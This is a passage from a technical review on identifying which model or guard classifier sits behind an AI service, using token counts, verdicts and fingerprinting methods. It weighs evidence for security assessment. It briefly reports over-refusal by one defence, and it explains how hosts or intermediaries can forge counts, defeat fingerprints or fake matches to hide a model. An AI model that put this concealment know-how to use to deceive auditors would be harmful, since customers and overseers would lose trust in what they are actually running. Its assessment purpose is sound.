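| Mandatory reasoning, with maximum effort as the default | 3 |
| Text, image and video input | 1 |

The context window is the amount of text a model can handle at once. Xi kept the six entries that matched on context window and maximum output as candidates for the next stage, to avoid discarding the right family too early.

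The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because its single remaining entry seems to have been Ox Alpha's own. Xi lists the three entries above it as Ox Alpha itself, GLM-5.3 and one called "glm-latest", and reports that no other entry in the catalogue had Ox Alpha's combination of image and video input. The useful result came from the previous step, which pointed to the GLM-5.3 line from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

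Xi then compared Ox Alpha's token counts with those of GLM-5.3 and other models on 20 texts of different lengths. The table gives Ox Alpha's count minus the other model's count.

| Compared model | Typical difference on short texts | Range over all texts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 | 75 | 75 only |
| step-3.7-flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| kimi-k3 | 2 | −1 to 5 |

An assessor who used only short texts could have concluded that Ox Alpha shared a tokenizer with step-3.7-flash, which had the same 75-token difference as the true family. Xi scored two decision rules on these five models:

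| Rule | Correct matches | False matches | Correct rejections | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short texts only | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All texts, no variation allowed | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of text length, because the short-text rule also allowed the difference to vary by two tokens. Without that allowance, it would have rejected kimi-k3, whose short-text differences were 2 and 4. The rule for all texts also rejected three more unrelated models, but their differences already varied on the short texts. The table shows the test succeeding for only one tokenizer, because both correct matches use the same one.

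Ox Alpha's counts were not always stable. In a separate set of 16 texts, it returned 105 tokens for one text and later 20 for the same one, while the other models' counts stayed at 30. Xi discarded that text under a rule that excludes any text on which the target's count changes. The other 15 texts still showed the 75-token difference. The rule is reasonable if the assessor applies it before looking at the candidates, as Xi's protocol requires, because otherwise the assessor could use it to remove inconvenient results.

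On 26 August, Zhipu AI announced that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. Xi had correctly identified the family and the version line but had made no prediction about the "Flash" variant. The next day Xi sent four of the original texts to the public model, through both OpenRouter and Zhipu's own service. Each text used 75 fewer tokens than it had on Ox Alpha. Two short texts went from 102 tokens each to 27, a longer Chinese text from 198 to 123, and a longer English one from 197 to 122.

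The extra 75 tokens may have included instructions to keep the model's identity secret, since the public version gave its name when asked and Ox Alpha had not. The token counts alone can't confirm this.

GLM-5.3-Flash shares its tokenizer with the earlier GLM-5 models but has a new architecture, so the token counts could identify the model family but not the specific network. The model's settings had changed by the time of its public release, when the context window was 1,310,720 tokens. An assessor who compared Ox Alpha's listing only with the released model's would have found a mismatch, so Xi recommends using archived copies of the listings from the time of launch.

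Xi checked how accurate such listings were for ten earlier anonymous releases whose developers were later known. Seven listings matched the official context window or other specifications, two were off by about 0.1%, and one had changed substantially between preview and release. Most of these listings had already named or hinted at the real model, so the check didn't test whether published settings can identify an unknown one.

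The audit is encouraging, but it is only one blind case. The protocol now recommends publicly depositing a prediction before the announcement, whereas Xi only kept dated measurements from 23 August. A separate community investigation had reported the constant difference first. The audit needed only roughly 100 requests and 10,000 input tokens.

### The holdout study

Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested the same signal on models whose names were known. The study used 24 pairs of models on OpenRouter. In half of the pairs, both models came from the same named family, and in the other half they came from different families. Chen set the decision threshold on 12 development pairs and tested it on the 12 holdout pairs. Each pair received 30 texts three times, including English, Chinese, code, emoji, web addresses and unusual spacing.

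Chen's score for a pair of models is the share of texts on which their token counts differ by the most common amount. If the counts differ by 75 tokens on 27 of 30 texts, the score is 0.9. A pair's final score is the average over three repeats. Chen counted a repeat only if both models had valid counts for at least 20 texts and at least 80% of all texts. Chen included a pair only if all three repeats met that condition.

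On the development set, same-family pairs scored from 0.789 to 1.00, and different-family pairs from 0.267 to 0.533. Any threshold in the gap would have separated the two groups perfectly. Chen's procedure averaged two of these tied thresholds, the midpoint of the gap (0.661) and its upper edge (0.789), to get 0.725. Chen fixed that value before testing on the holdout set.

| Result | Development | Holdout |
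|---|---|---|
| Usable pairs | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Same-family pairs recognised | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Different-family pairs rejected | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Sensitivity, the share of same-family pairs that the test recognised, was 0.50 on the holdout set, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.85. Specificity, the share of different-family pairs that it rejected, was 1.00, with an interval of 0.342 to 1.00. The specificity estimate is based on only two pairs, so quoting it without its interval could mislead readers. The data are compatible with a test that wrongly matches well over half of different-family pairs.

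The six unusable pairs failed for practical reasons. Rate limits blocked many requests, and the account's data policy left one pair with no available service. The token count was missing from 157 successful holdout responses, and another 189 requests failed. Chen recorded these as missing measurements, not as evidence that the models differed. Entering zeros instead would have produced apparent differences between models that had not been compared.

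The two missed pairs were Qwen3.8 Flash with Qwen3.8 27B, which scored 0.544, and dated releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, which scored 0.433. The undated DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro services had scored 0.789 in development, above the threshold, so the result for these two products depended on which releases Chen compared. Chen can't tell whether the tokenizer, the hidden prompt, the routing or the method of counting was responsible.

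### What matching and differing counts support

The two studies agree where they overlap. Chen gave GLM-5.3 Flash and GLM-5.2 a perfect score of 1.00, and Xi found that Ox Alpha differed from both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 by the same constant amount. Chen could not finish comparing GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.3 Flash because of rate limits.

The studies reach different conclusions mainly because they use the counts to test different claims. Xi tested for a shared tokenizer, and inferring the GLM family from it worked because the GLM-5 models happen to share one. Chen tested for family membership across several developers, and developers can change a tokenizer or a prompt template within a family. Testing more texts would not fix this, since it would only measure the difference in counts more precisely.

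Xi's stricter rule wouldn't solve this problem either. If Chen had required the same difference on every text, three of the six same-family pairs in development would have failed, because their average scores were below 1.00. Discarding texts with unstable counts might have let some of them pass. A stricter rule reduces false matches but misses more true ones, and neither study is large enough to measure that trade-off well.

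If the difference in token counts stays constant over long and varied texts, the two services probably share what Chen calls a tokenization stack, meaning the tokenizer and the way the service wraps and counts the text. If the difference varies, the services may still belong to the same family, so token counts alone are not enough to rule a family out.

Matching a guard to a particular tokenizer may be more useful than identifying its model family if the assessor is worried about weaknesses that come from how the guard splits text. The assessor would still have to show that the tokenizer affects the guard's robustness.

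Both studies tested chat models rather than guard models. The arithmetic should also work for a generative guard served through an ordinary chat interface that reports token counts, because the policy text acts as a hidden prompt. If the operator changes the policy between tests, the difference will shift even though the tokenizer is the same.

An encoder guard normally adds only a few special tokens to the text, so the reported count should be only slightly higher than a local count. With longer texts, the reported count may stop rising at 512 tokens if the service cuts its input there. If the service splits the text into segments, each segment may add its own special tokens, and the difference would then rise in steps. An assessor who knows the guard's limit can avoid both problems by keeping the texts below it, while still making them long enough that a wrong tokenizer is unlikely to match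 by chance.

### What moderation services return

Identification from token counts and service settings depends on which fields a service returns, and most large moderation services don't return the token count.

Mistral, a French AI company, is a partial exception. The example reply in its *Moderation & Guardrailing* has a `usage` block with 123 prompt tokens, no completion tokens and a total of 212. The total isn't the sum of the other two, so it's unclear how Mistral counts tokens. The example may also be out of date, since it lacks the jailbreaking category that the page lists for the model. The formal reference, Mistral's *Classifiers*, lists only an identifier, the model name and the results. A customer has to send a request to find out whether the service returns the count.

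If it is, the customer should send one text per request. Mistral's example gives one count for two sentences, which makes it harder to see what the service added to each. The customer also has to check which model the count describes. In Mistral's example of a guardrail running as part of a chat request, the reply lists 11 prompt tokens next to the name of the chat model, `mistral-small-latest`. That count presumably belongs to the chat model, so it would identify the wrong tokenizer.

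When a Mistral guardrail blocks a request, the documented error includes the moderation model's name, `mistral-moderation-2603`, and the category scores and thresholds. The name identifies the product version without token counts, but it does not identify the base model or tokenizer.

Other services report different units. AWS's *apply_guardrail* documents usage in "policy units" and coverage in characters, with no token count. AWS's *GuardrailChecksUsageResults*, for a related interface, also uses text units. A character count doesn't depend on the guard's tokenizer, so it can't help identify it.

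According to OpenAI's *Moderations*, the reply contains an identifier, a model name and the results, which include flags and scores for each category. The example reply for Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which looks for prompt attacks, has a true-or-false value for the user's prompt and one for each attached document, but no scores.

Length limits may also be a clue. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* gives the limit for Prompt Shields as 10,000 characters, which doesn't help identify the tokenizer. Google Cloud gives the limits for its Model Armor service in tokens, and the limit is 65,536 for the prompt-injection filter and two other filters. In principle, an assessor could check whether texts with very different numbers of characters per token reach the limit at the same token count.

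That test may not work in practice. Google Cloud describes a token as about four characters and refers readers to the guide for its Gemini models, so the service could be using Gemini's tokenizer or estimating the count from the number of characters. For the Sensitive Data Protection filter, Model Armor enforces a limit of 0.5 MB, and the documented 130,000 tokens is only an approximate equivalent for English text. Even an exact token limit might come from a separate counter in front of the classifier. Asking Google makes more sense than sending a long series of very large texts.

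The limit matters more for the operator's own configuration. If the input exceeds the limit and a Model Armor filter finds nothing, the filter reports that it skipped the scan instead of returning "no match". An operator should make sure the product doesn't treat a skipped scan as a safe verdict.

| Service | Documented result | Unit of the length limit | What an assessor can still compare |
|---|---|---|---|
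| Mistral moderation | Scores and flags; token count in one example | Not given | Token counts if present; otherwise scores |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | Match, no match or skipped | Tokens for most text filters | Verdicts; possibly the limit |
| AWS ApplyGuardrail | Verdicts, confidence levels, policy units and characters | Not given | Verdicts and confidence levels |
| OpenAI moderation | Scores and flags | Not given | Scores |
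| Microsoft Prompt Shields | True or false | Characters | Verdicts |

"Not given" means the pages describing these replies list no limit. For most of the services, an assessor trying to identify the model from outside has to use its decisions or scores.

Other settings can help identify a guard, although guards have fewer settings than chat models. A verdict with Qwen3Guard's three labels, including "controversial", would be a fairly distinctive clue. A list of harm categories would be a weaker one, because an operator can rewrite the policy in a guard such as Llama Guard without changing the model. A 512-token limit would be the weakest of the three, because many encoder models have one.

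Providers also change their settings and models, so the assessor should save a dated copy of the documentation with the test results. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, the prompt-injection filter's limit was 10,000 tokens in July 2025, less than a sixth of the later figure. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns customers that they may need to adjust rules that rely on its scores.

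### Forged and missing counts

Sometimes a company other than the model's developer supplies the token count. CometAPI's *Create Moderation* describes a reseller's version of OpenAI's moderation interface that adds a `usage` field for billing and monitoring, which OpenAI's own response lacks. The reseller may calculate the count with a different tokenizer from the guard's, and an assessor could then mistake that tokenizer for the guard's.

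A dishonest intermediary could also copy the token counts of a better model. Xi tested this by serving answers from a Kimi model while reporting the token counts of GLM-5.3. The forged counts matched a GLM-5.3 reference on every text, and the token-count test accepted the service. In the live version of the experiment, the honest counts would have varied from 3 to 9 tokens below GLM-5.3's. The answers exposed the substitution by identifying the model as Kimi, from Moonshot AI.

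A classifier that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" can't be caught that way. The assessor would have to compare its scores or verdicts with those of a known copy, and treat any conflict with the token counts as a reason to distrust both. Using only differences between services removes a fixed amount added to every count, but doesn't protect against counts forged separately for each text.

Token counts are more dependable for detecting changes that nobody has tried to hide. In another of Xi's experiments, a service kept the name GLM-5.3 while switching to GPT-4o mini. Its token counts matched a saved GLM-5.3 reference before the switch, and the differences ranged from −7 to 23 afterwards. A customer could monitor a guard the same way if it returns token counts. This method would miss a replacement that uses the same tokenizer, which is quite likely when a developer retrains its own guard.

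An assessor who lacks token counts may be unable to identify the model family. Big Pickle, an anonymous model on another platform, had a published context window of 200,000 tokens, which was consistent with GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. Without usable token counts, Xi recorded only a low-to-medium-confidence guess at its family. The only evidence for a third model, Aurora, was a context window of 128,000 tokens. Because that size was so common, Xi recorded "cannot attribute".

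A finding that the model could not be identified is useful to a client, because a wrong name could lead a security team to test for the wrong weaknesses and skip others. The report should also explain why identification failed. If the service returns no token counts, the client could ask the supplier for them. If the counts match none of the 30 tokenizers tested, the service may use a private or modified tokenizer, or it may alter the text or the count.

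## Identification from the classifier's decisions

When a service returns no token counts, an assessor still has its verdicts, and guards disagree about some texts. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains models to estimate whether a guard's verdict is correct. It trains a separate model for each guard it tests (Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, Qwen3Guard 8B and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B) because each has a different pattern of right and wrong verdicts on the same inputs. That pattern could help an assessor recognise a guard, although *CorrectGuard* doesn't use it that way.

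### Why chat-model fingerprints don't carry over

Chat models are fairly easy to recognise by their wording. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models to answer everyday questions, such as "Name a sound", in one word. Many models give the same popular answers, but each also tends to repeat some unusual ones, such as "petrichor" where the others say "lavender".

Parikh counted how often each model gave each answer, then assigned new answers to the model most likely to have given them. This method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time from forty answers and 28.1% of the time from five, compared with 1.1% for guessing. Adding a one-line system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

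A guard classifier returns a label, so an assessor can't identify it by its wording. Nearly every guard returns "safe" for the text "Name a sound", so that verdict does little to identify the guard. Under Parikh's scoring rule, a model's score for an answer depends on how many times it gave that answer before, plus 0.1 so that a new answer doesn't count as impossible. Suppose two guards have each labelled a text eight times. If both always returned "safe", another "safe" raises both scores equally. If one always returned "safe" and the other always "unsafe", the guard that matches a single new verdict is favoured by (8 + 0.1) / (0 + 0.1), or 81 to 1.

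The same statistics could therefore work with two labels, if the assessor had enough texts that split the candidates, which ordinary texts rarely do.

Asking a guarded chatbot the one-word questions doesn't solve the problem either, because the answers identify the LLM and not the guard. *AdaptPrint* (2026), another method for chat models, computes its fingerprint from an LLM's responses under a particular configuration. The paper mentions guards only as filters that a service may place around the LLM. A guard that returned a written explanation with each verdict might be an exception, because the wording of its explanations could be compared.

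Mathematical analysis also gives a reason to expect less from labels. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single unit of a neural network, Y = f(WX + K), where X is the input, W the weight, K a constant and f a non-linear function. It uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observation can determine an unknown quantity, here W. The gradient is how fast the output changes with the input. Under a first-order approximation, it carries more than four times as much information about W as the output itself. The paper's method therefore estimates gradients by replacing words in a prompt and measuring how the LLM's written answer changes.

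With hard labels, that measurement would usually be zero, because replacing one word in a harmless text nearly always leaves the verdict at "safe", whichever guard is running. The verdict would change only for texts close to a guard's decision boundary.

Hard labels are better suited to finding out what a classifier's categories mean. In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the meaning of each label by collecting varied sentences that received it. Averaged over several classifiers, about 92% of the sentences they generated for a label received it. The method could help a customer understand an undocumented category in a moderation service. It wouldn't identify the base model, because two developers can teach the same category to different base models.

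### Teacher-model fingerprinting

The idea of tracing a classifier to its base model from labels alone goes back to *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021; this Chen is not the author of the token-count study). The paper calls the public base model the teacher and the classifier built on it the student.

A student usually keeps most of the teacher's layers, which turn an input into an internal representation, and adds new layers that turn the representation into a label. Suppose an assessor has two inputs that look different but that one candidate teacher represents almost identically. If the student uses that teacher's layers, its new layers receive nearly the same representation for both inputs and should give them the same label. A student of another teacher would probably represent the two inputs differently, so it is less likely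 to give them the same label.

For each candidate, the assessor sends a set of such pairs and computes the matching proportion:

P = pairs whose two labels match / all pairs sent

The candidate with the highest proportion is the best guess. If even the highest proportion falls below a threshold, the answer is "none of these". Chen and colleagues set the threshold from the number of classes, c:

threshold = the larger of 1.5 / c and 0.3

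A classifier that assigned labels at random would match on 1/c of the pairs, so the first term keeps the threshold above chance. The 0.3 came from trials on a separate set of clothing images. The threshold is 0.3 for a classifier with ten classes and 0.75 for one with two.

The main experiment covered seven candidate teachers and six image-labelling tasks, with three students for each combination, or 126 students. Each pair takes two queries, and the assessor has to send pairs for every candidate.

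| Pairs per candidate | Queries for seven candidates | Students traced to the right teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 50 of 126 |
| 5 | 70 | 106 of 126 |
| 10 | 140 | 120 of 126 |
| 20 | 280 | 123 of 126 |
| 50 | 700 | 126 of 126 |

Two of the candidates were versions of AlexNet from different publishers. The method distinguished their student models, so its results depended on the trained weights and not just the architecture. For a guard, a correct match would identify the specific base model, and the assessor could then look up the tokenizer in that model's files.

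The "none of these" answer was less reliable. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the method wrongly named a candidate for five of 18 students of a teacher outside the candidate set, and for five of 36 classifiers that had no teacher.

### The problem with two labels

Only one of the six tasks, telling dogs from cats, had a two-way verdict like a guard's. The method identified the teachers of all 21 students on that task correctly, but by smaller margins. On three students of a teacher called VGG16, the pairs for a different candidate, VGG19, matched 66%, 76% and 86% of the time. On a task with 100 classes, the figures were 13%, 4% and 8%. Two of the dog-and-cat figures are above the 75% threshold, so if VGG16 had been missing from the candidate set, the method would have named a wrong teacher for those two students.

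Chance matches would be a bigger problem with guards, because their two labels are so uneven. If a guard labels 95% of the test texts "safe" and its labels for the two texts in a pair are unrelated, those labels still match with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. Every wrong candidate would then easily pass a 0.75 threshold.

To address this problem, Chen and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, which excludes matches on the most common label and requires at least seven matches on other labels. The threshold comes from their test for ruling out, at a 1% significance level, a classifier that assigns labels at random. With 50 pairs per candidate, 125 of the 126 students met the requirement, and the method identified all 125 correctly. When the pairs came from random noise instead of real photographs, only 41 students met it even with 100 pairs, but the method identified all 41 correctly.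 Without the stricter rule, accuracy on the noise images was 65%.

For the guard in the example, only matches on "unsafe" would count. If the guard descends from the candidate, a pair matches whenever the original text is among the 5% that the guard flags, so seven matches take about 140 pairs. If the verdicts are unrelated, both are "unsafe" only 0.25% of the time, and seven matches take about 2,800 pairs. The rule therefore separates the two cases well, using about 280 queries per candidate.

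That calculation relies on an assumption that may fail for text. If a person would see both texts in a pair as harmful, most guards will flag both, whatever their base model, so a result that rules out a random classifier doesn't rule out another competent guard.

### What fine-tuning does to the signal

In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues froze the teacher's layers and trained only the new ones. Guard developers usually change the base model's weights too, which makes its representations differ more from the original model's. When the researchers also trained the teacher's last one to five blocks, accuracy generally fell.

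The evidence weakened most for three networks that use batch normalisation, which keeps running averages of the data it processes. Those averages change when the developer trains on new data. BERT and Llama use types of normalisation that keep no such averages, so this cause wouldn't affect guards built on them, but that doesn't establish how well the method would work on them overall.

Shortening the network also removed evidence. The method identified all 126 students when developers had dropped the teacher's last block, but only 83 when they had dropped the last two. In these trials, the assessor had to infer how much of the teacher remained.

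In another experiment, the researchers trained some teachers further and then tried to tell students of the modified versions from students of the originals. This is closer to the problem of telling a guard from its own derivatives. They identified the correct teacher for 19 of 27 students of modified teachers and 15 of 27 students of originals. With six candidates, this is well above guessing, but it suggests that the method identifies the lineage more easily than the exact version.

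All these experiments used images. Chen and colleagues thought that the same strategy could work for language models such as BERT, but left that to future work. Close pairs may be harder to find in text, because text changes in whole characters and tokens, whereas an image can change by tiny amounts at every pixel. The results support the idea that a base model leaves traces in a classifier's labels, but they don't provide an accuracy figure that an assessor could quote for a text guard.

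### AP-Test

Yang and colleagues tested guards directly with AP-Test, a method for checking whether a chatbot is running a particular guard or a derivative of it. The method uses texts that this candidate guard flags as unsafe but other guards and the LLM accept. If the chatbot refuses these texts about as often as the candidate flags them, it is probably running the candidate or a derivative.

The researchers first measure r_t, the share of the test texts that the candidate flags on its own. They then measure r, the share that the chatbot refuses, and combine the two into a match score:

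match score = (min(r, r_t) / r_t)²

The score runs from 0 to 1. Taking the smaller of r and r_t keeps it from rising above 1 when the chatbot refuses more texts than the candidate would. Squaring lowers the score for partial matches, so a chatbot that refuses half as often as the candidate would scores only 0.25.

A score above 0.5 counts as a match. Since the square root of 0.5 is about 0.707, a chatbot matches only if its refusal rate is above about 71% of the candidate's flag rate. For example, a candidate that flags 33 of 50 test texts has r_t = 0.66. A chatbot with 24 refusals scores (24/33)², or 0.53, and matches. With 23 refusals, it scores 0.49 and does not match.

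The four candidates were WildGuard and the first three versions of Llama Guard. Yang and colleagues built 11 systems for each of two LLMs, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. One system had no guard, and the other ten each had a different guard. The ten guards were the four candidates, two Aegis guards, three sizes of ShieldGemma, and GPT-4o acting as a guard. They tested the guards at the input and at the output. In every setting, AP-Test classified all 11 systems correctly for each candidate.

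These are some of the scores, with the refusal rate that each one implies:

| Candidate | Guard actually running | Position and LLM | Match score | Refusals relative to the candidate's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | WildGuard | Input, Llama 3.1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| WildGuard | Any other guard | Input, Llama 3.1 | At most 0.05 | At most 22% |
| Llama Guard | Aegis Defensive | Input, Llama 3.1 | 1.00 | 100% or more |
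| Llama Guard | Aegis Permissive | Input, Llama 3.1 | 0.81 | 90% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Input, Llama 3.1 | 0.22 | 47% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Output, Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 66% |
| Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | Output, Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | Output, GPT-4o | 0.01 | 10% |

The two Aegis guards are derived from the first Llama Guard, so their high scores are correct matches. The highest non-match score was 0.44, so any cut-off between that and 0.81 would have classified every score in this table correctly. This supports the researchers' claim that the exact cut-off hardly matters.

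However, this gap in scores may amount to only a few refusals. Each candidate had 50 test texts, so if the researchers sent each text once, the system that scored 0.44 was at most three refusals short of a false match.

In that near miss, AP-Test correctly treated Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 as different guards, even though their base models, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, share a tokenizer. An assessor who gets no match for Llama Guard 2 therefore can't conclude that the system uses a different tokenizer or model family. A match is more informative because it narrows the candidates to a specific guard and its derivatives, which would normally share a tokenizer.

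The method depends heavily on how specific the test texts are to one guard model. In one trial, Yang and colleagues dropped the requirement that other models consider the texts safe. Llama Guard 3 then flagged 98% of its own test texts, but a system running WildGuard also refused 86% of them. That gives a match score of 0.77, a clear false match.

The AP-Test paper excludes rule-based filters and general-purpose LLMs with a moderation instruction as targets for identification, though it uses GPT-4o as one of the wrong answers. It also excludes closed proprietary guards, which it describes as a harder problem. An assessor needs a copy of a candidate guard to prepare test texts for it, so AP-Test can't confirm that a service runs a guard that its developer never released.

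### How much a match is worth

A match can be wrong even at an accuracy of 1.00, because the chance that it is right also depends on how likely the candidate was before the test.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a system uses a particular guard. The test detects the guard in 95% of systems that use it and wrongly reports it in 5% of systems that don't. Out of 2,000 such systems, 100 use the guard, and the test detects it in 95 of them. It also reports the guard in 95 of the 1,900 systems that don't use it, so only half of the 190 matches are right.

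In general, with prior probability p, sensitivity s (the detection rate) and false-positive rate f:

chance that a match is right = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

The same test is much more useful for checking a supplier's claim. If the assessor is already 80% confident that the supplier has named the guard correctly, a match raises that confidence to 98.7%.

Testing more candidates raises the chance of a false match. If the assessor tests 20 guards, none of which is in use, and each test has a 5% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the errors are independent.

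AP-Test made no false matches in these experiments, but its false-positive rate could still be well above zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false match in n independent negative systems is (1 − f)ⁿ. An upper bound on f is the highest rate for which that chance is at least 5%.

Each candidate had 11 systems per LLM. Ten were negatives for WildGuard, Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, but only eight were for the first Llama Guard, because its two derivatives count as correct matches. The next table gives the bound for different ways of counting and the resulting probability that a match is correct, assuming a 5% prior and 95% sensitivity.

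| Negative systems treated as independent | Upper bound on the false-positive rate | Chance that a match is right at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10: one candidate, one LLM, one position | 26% | 16% |
| 38: all four candidates | 7.6% | 40% |
| 152: all candidates, both LLMs, both positions | 2.0% | 72% |

The last row is too optimistic because the same ten guards appear repeatedly. Testing ShieldGemma behind a second LLM gives little evidence of how another developer's guard would behave. An estimate of how often an unfamiliar guard would cause a false match can draw on at most nine other guards, several of which are closely related. The first row is therefore the more reasonable guide, though the true rate may be much lower. Even with a false-positive rate of 26%, a match would be right about 94% of the time at a prior of 80%.

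There is even less evidence on how often AP-Test detects derivatives. It detected both Aegis guards, but two successes out of two are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 22%, and both guards come from the same developer. The other correct matches were for the exact guards the researchers had used to prepare the test texts, so they provide little evidence of whether AP-Test would detect a guard that an operator has trained further.

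Repeating the same test on the same system would add little, because a guard that wrongly flags a text once will probably flag it again. A different kind of evidence is more useful. In the 5% example, a match is 19 times as likely if the guard is present as if it is absent, so a match raises the probability that the guard is present from 5% to 50%. A second, independent result of the same strength, perhaps from token counts, would raise it to 95%.

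### Refusals from the LLM itself

An assessor who tests a finished chatbot counts refusals, but these may come from the LLM rather than the guard. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how many came from each in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. They put WildGuard in front of two open LLMs and sent 100 harmful requests in each setting. In this table, the guard's share is the number of requests it blocked divided by all refusals.

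| What the guard received | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the LLM | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the request, which was outside the input it reads | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The undisguised request, supplied by the evaluator | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

A deployed guard would never be in the last setting, because an attacker wouldn't send it the undisguised request along with the disguised one. In the middle setting, an outsider would see between 62 and 74 refusals and might attribute them all to the guard, although the LLM made more than half of them.

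Systems with similar refusal rates can also have guards that behave very differently. In another comparison, a system with a guard that reads both text and images refused 100 of 100 requests, and a system with a text-only guard refused 91. The first guard made 99 of its system's 100 refusals, and the text-only guard made none of the 91.

Refusals by the LLM raise the match score, so they tend to cause false matches. For a candidate that flags 90% of its test texts, a system with a different guard or no guard would match if its LLM refused more than about 64% of them. AP-Test avoids refusals by using texts that LLMs should treat as harmless. This worked with Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, but a more cautious LLM might refuse many of the same texts. An assessor who knows which LLM the product uses and can reach it without the guard can check for such refusals by sending it the test texts.

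The match score also can't distinguish a matching guard from a system that refuses almost everything, because a system that refuses every text scores 1.00 for every candidate. Zhang and colleagues found one defence that refused 74% to 100% of harmless requests on Google's Gemini models in some settings. An assessor should therefore send ordinary harmless texts as a control and be suspicious if several unrelated candidates match at once.

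When a guard blocks a request, it returns a fixed message in place of the LLM's answer, so the product's operator can easily separate the guard's refusals from the LLM's own by counting exact copies of that message. An outsider has to infer the source. According to Zhang and colleagues, Hackett and Garraghan did this in 2026 from response codes, timing and writing style, with an F1 score of 0.98. An authorised assessor would usually do better to ask the client for logs. A moderation service that the assessor can query directly avoids the problem, because there is no LLM in between.

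### Unknown, reconfigured and stacked guards

A method that always picks the closest candidate will give a wrong name whenever the real guard is missing from the candidate set. Parikh's method works this way and would assign an unfamiliar chat model to the most similar candidate. Parikh didn't test a way to reject unfamiliar models. AP-Test is better designed in this respect because it judges each candidate separately and can reject all of them. But its negative systems included only ten guards in total, and most proprietary services run something other than those ten.

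A known model can also be hard to recognize because of its settings. In an audit of hosted chat models, Parikh found that a service advertised as Kimi K2.5 answered like the older Kimi K2. Three other providers' copies of K2.5 also resembled K2 once Parikh turned their reasoning off, so the service was probably running K2.5 with reasoning off. The equivalent for a guard would be a stricter threshold or a rewritten policy. Yang and colleagues ran their guards with default settings, so their results don't show how far an operator can change the settings before the match disappears.

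Products may also run several guards. Yang and colleagues tested 36 combinations on Llama 3.1. Each had one of five guards or no guard at the input, and the same six options at the output. AP-Test again had an accuracy of 1.00. Only 25 of the 36 systems had a guard in both positions, and five of those used the same guard in both.

An additional guard that can block a text on its own can only add refusals, so it won't hide the candidate, but it can make a false match more likely. Suppose that a candidate flags 90% of its test texts and that two unrelated guards each flag 45% of them. Either guard alone gives a match score of 0.25. If their errors are independent, together they refuse about 70% of the texts, which gives a score of 0.60 and a false match. The guards in Yang and colleagues' experiments overlapped much less than this.

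An operator can also block a text only when two guards both flag it, which would make the candidate easy to miss. AP-Test uses texts that other guards pass, so the second guard would pass nearly all of them, and the match score would be close to zero even though the candidate is running. The 36 combinations didn't include this arrangement. It could matter for services like the Azure OpenAI filter, which Microsoft describes as an ensemble without saying how the models' decisions are combined.

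### Deliberate concealment

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when the company hosting a model, unlike the operators discussed so far, tries to defeat identification. It studies ten LLM fingerprinting schemes, which are designed to let developers prove that someone is using their model without permission. The host knows how each scheme works but not the secret choices behind a particular fingerprint.

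For nine of the schemes, 94% to 100% of the fingerprint queries failed to identify the model, and for the tenth, 65% failed. The models kept most of their accuracy on ordinary tasks, so users might not have noticed a difference. The schemes' developers had mostly tested whether their fingerprints survived normal changes such as further training, which are much easier to withstand than a host's determined efforts to defeat them.

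These results don't give a failure rate for guards, because they are for models that write text and most of the schemes rely on fingerprints that a developer has planted in the model. One of the ten schemes, ProFLingo, is closer to AP-Test because it looks for behaviour that a model already has. Yang and colleagues also took some of their experimental settings from it. All of ProFLingo's fingerprint queries failed against the hostile host, so AP-Test may do no better.

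Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on classifiers. On one image task, their method identified all 21 students when the operator used no defense. When the operator randomly cropped and resized each image before classifying it, the method identified 13. When the operator retrained the student so that its representations differed from the teacher's, the method identified only seven. Cropping reduced the classifier's average accuracy from 77.5% to 72.3%. Retraining increased it to 79.1%, perhaps because it also fine-tuned the model.

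An operator could weaken a fingerprint in these ways without meaning to, since many services clean or shorten text before classifying it, and developers retrain guards to improve them. A failure to match is therefore weak evidence that a guard is absent, even when the operator has no reason to hide it. An operator could also fake a match. Parikh notes that a provider who knows the test questions could send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. A company selling a guard under a well-known name could do the same with a published set of test texts, and a customer who used only those texts would wrongly confirm the name. Using new texts for each assessment would make this harder, provided they distinguish the candidates as well as the published ones do.

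## Whether the tokenizer predicts robustness

Identifying a guard's model family is useful for security mainly if the family indicates which inputs the guard is likely to misjudge. It could do so because the family suggests which tokenizer the guard inherited, and the way that tokenizer splits text supposedly determines which changes to an input will confuse the guard. In 2025, the security company HiddenLayer reported a weakness that affected classifiers with some types of tokenizer and not others.

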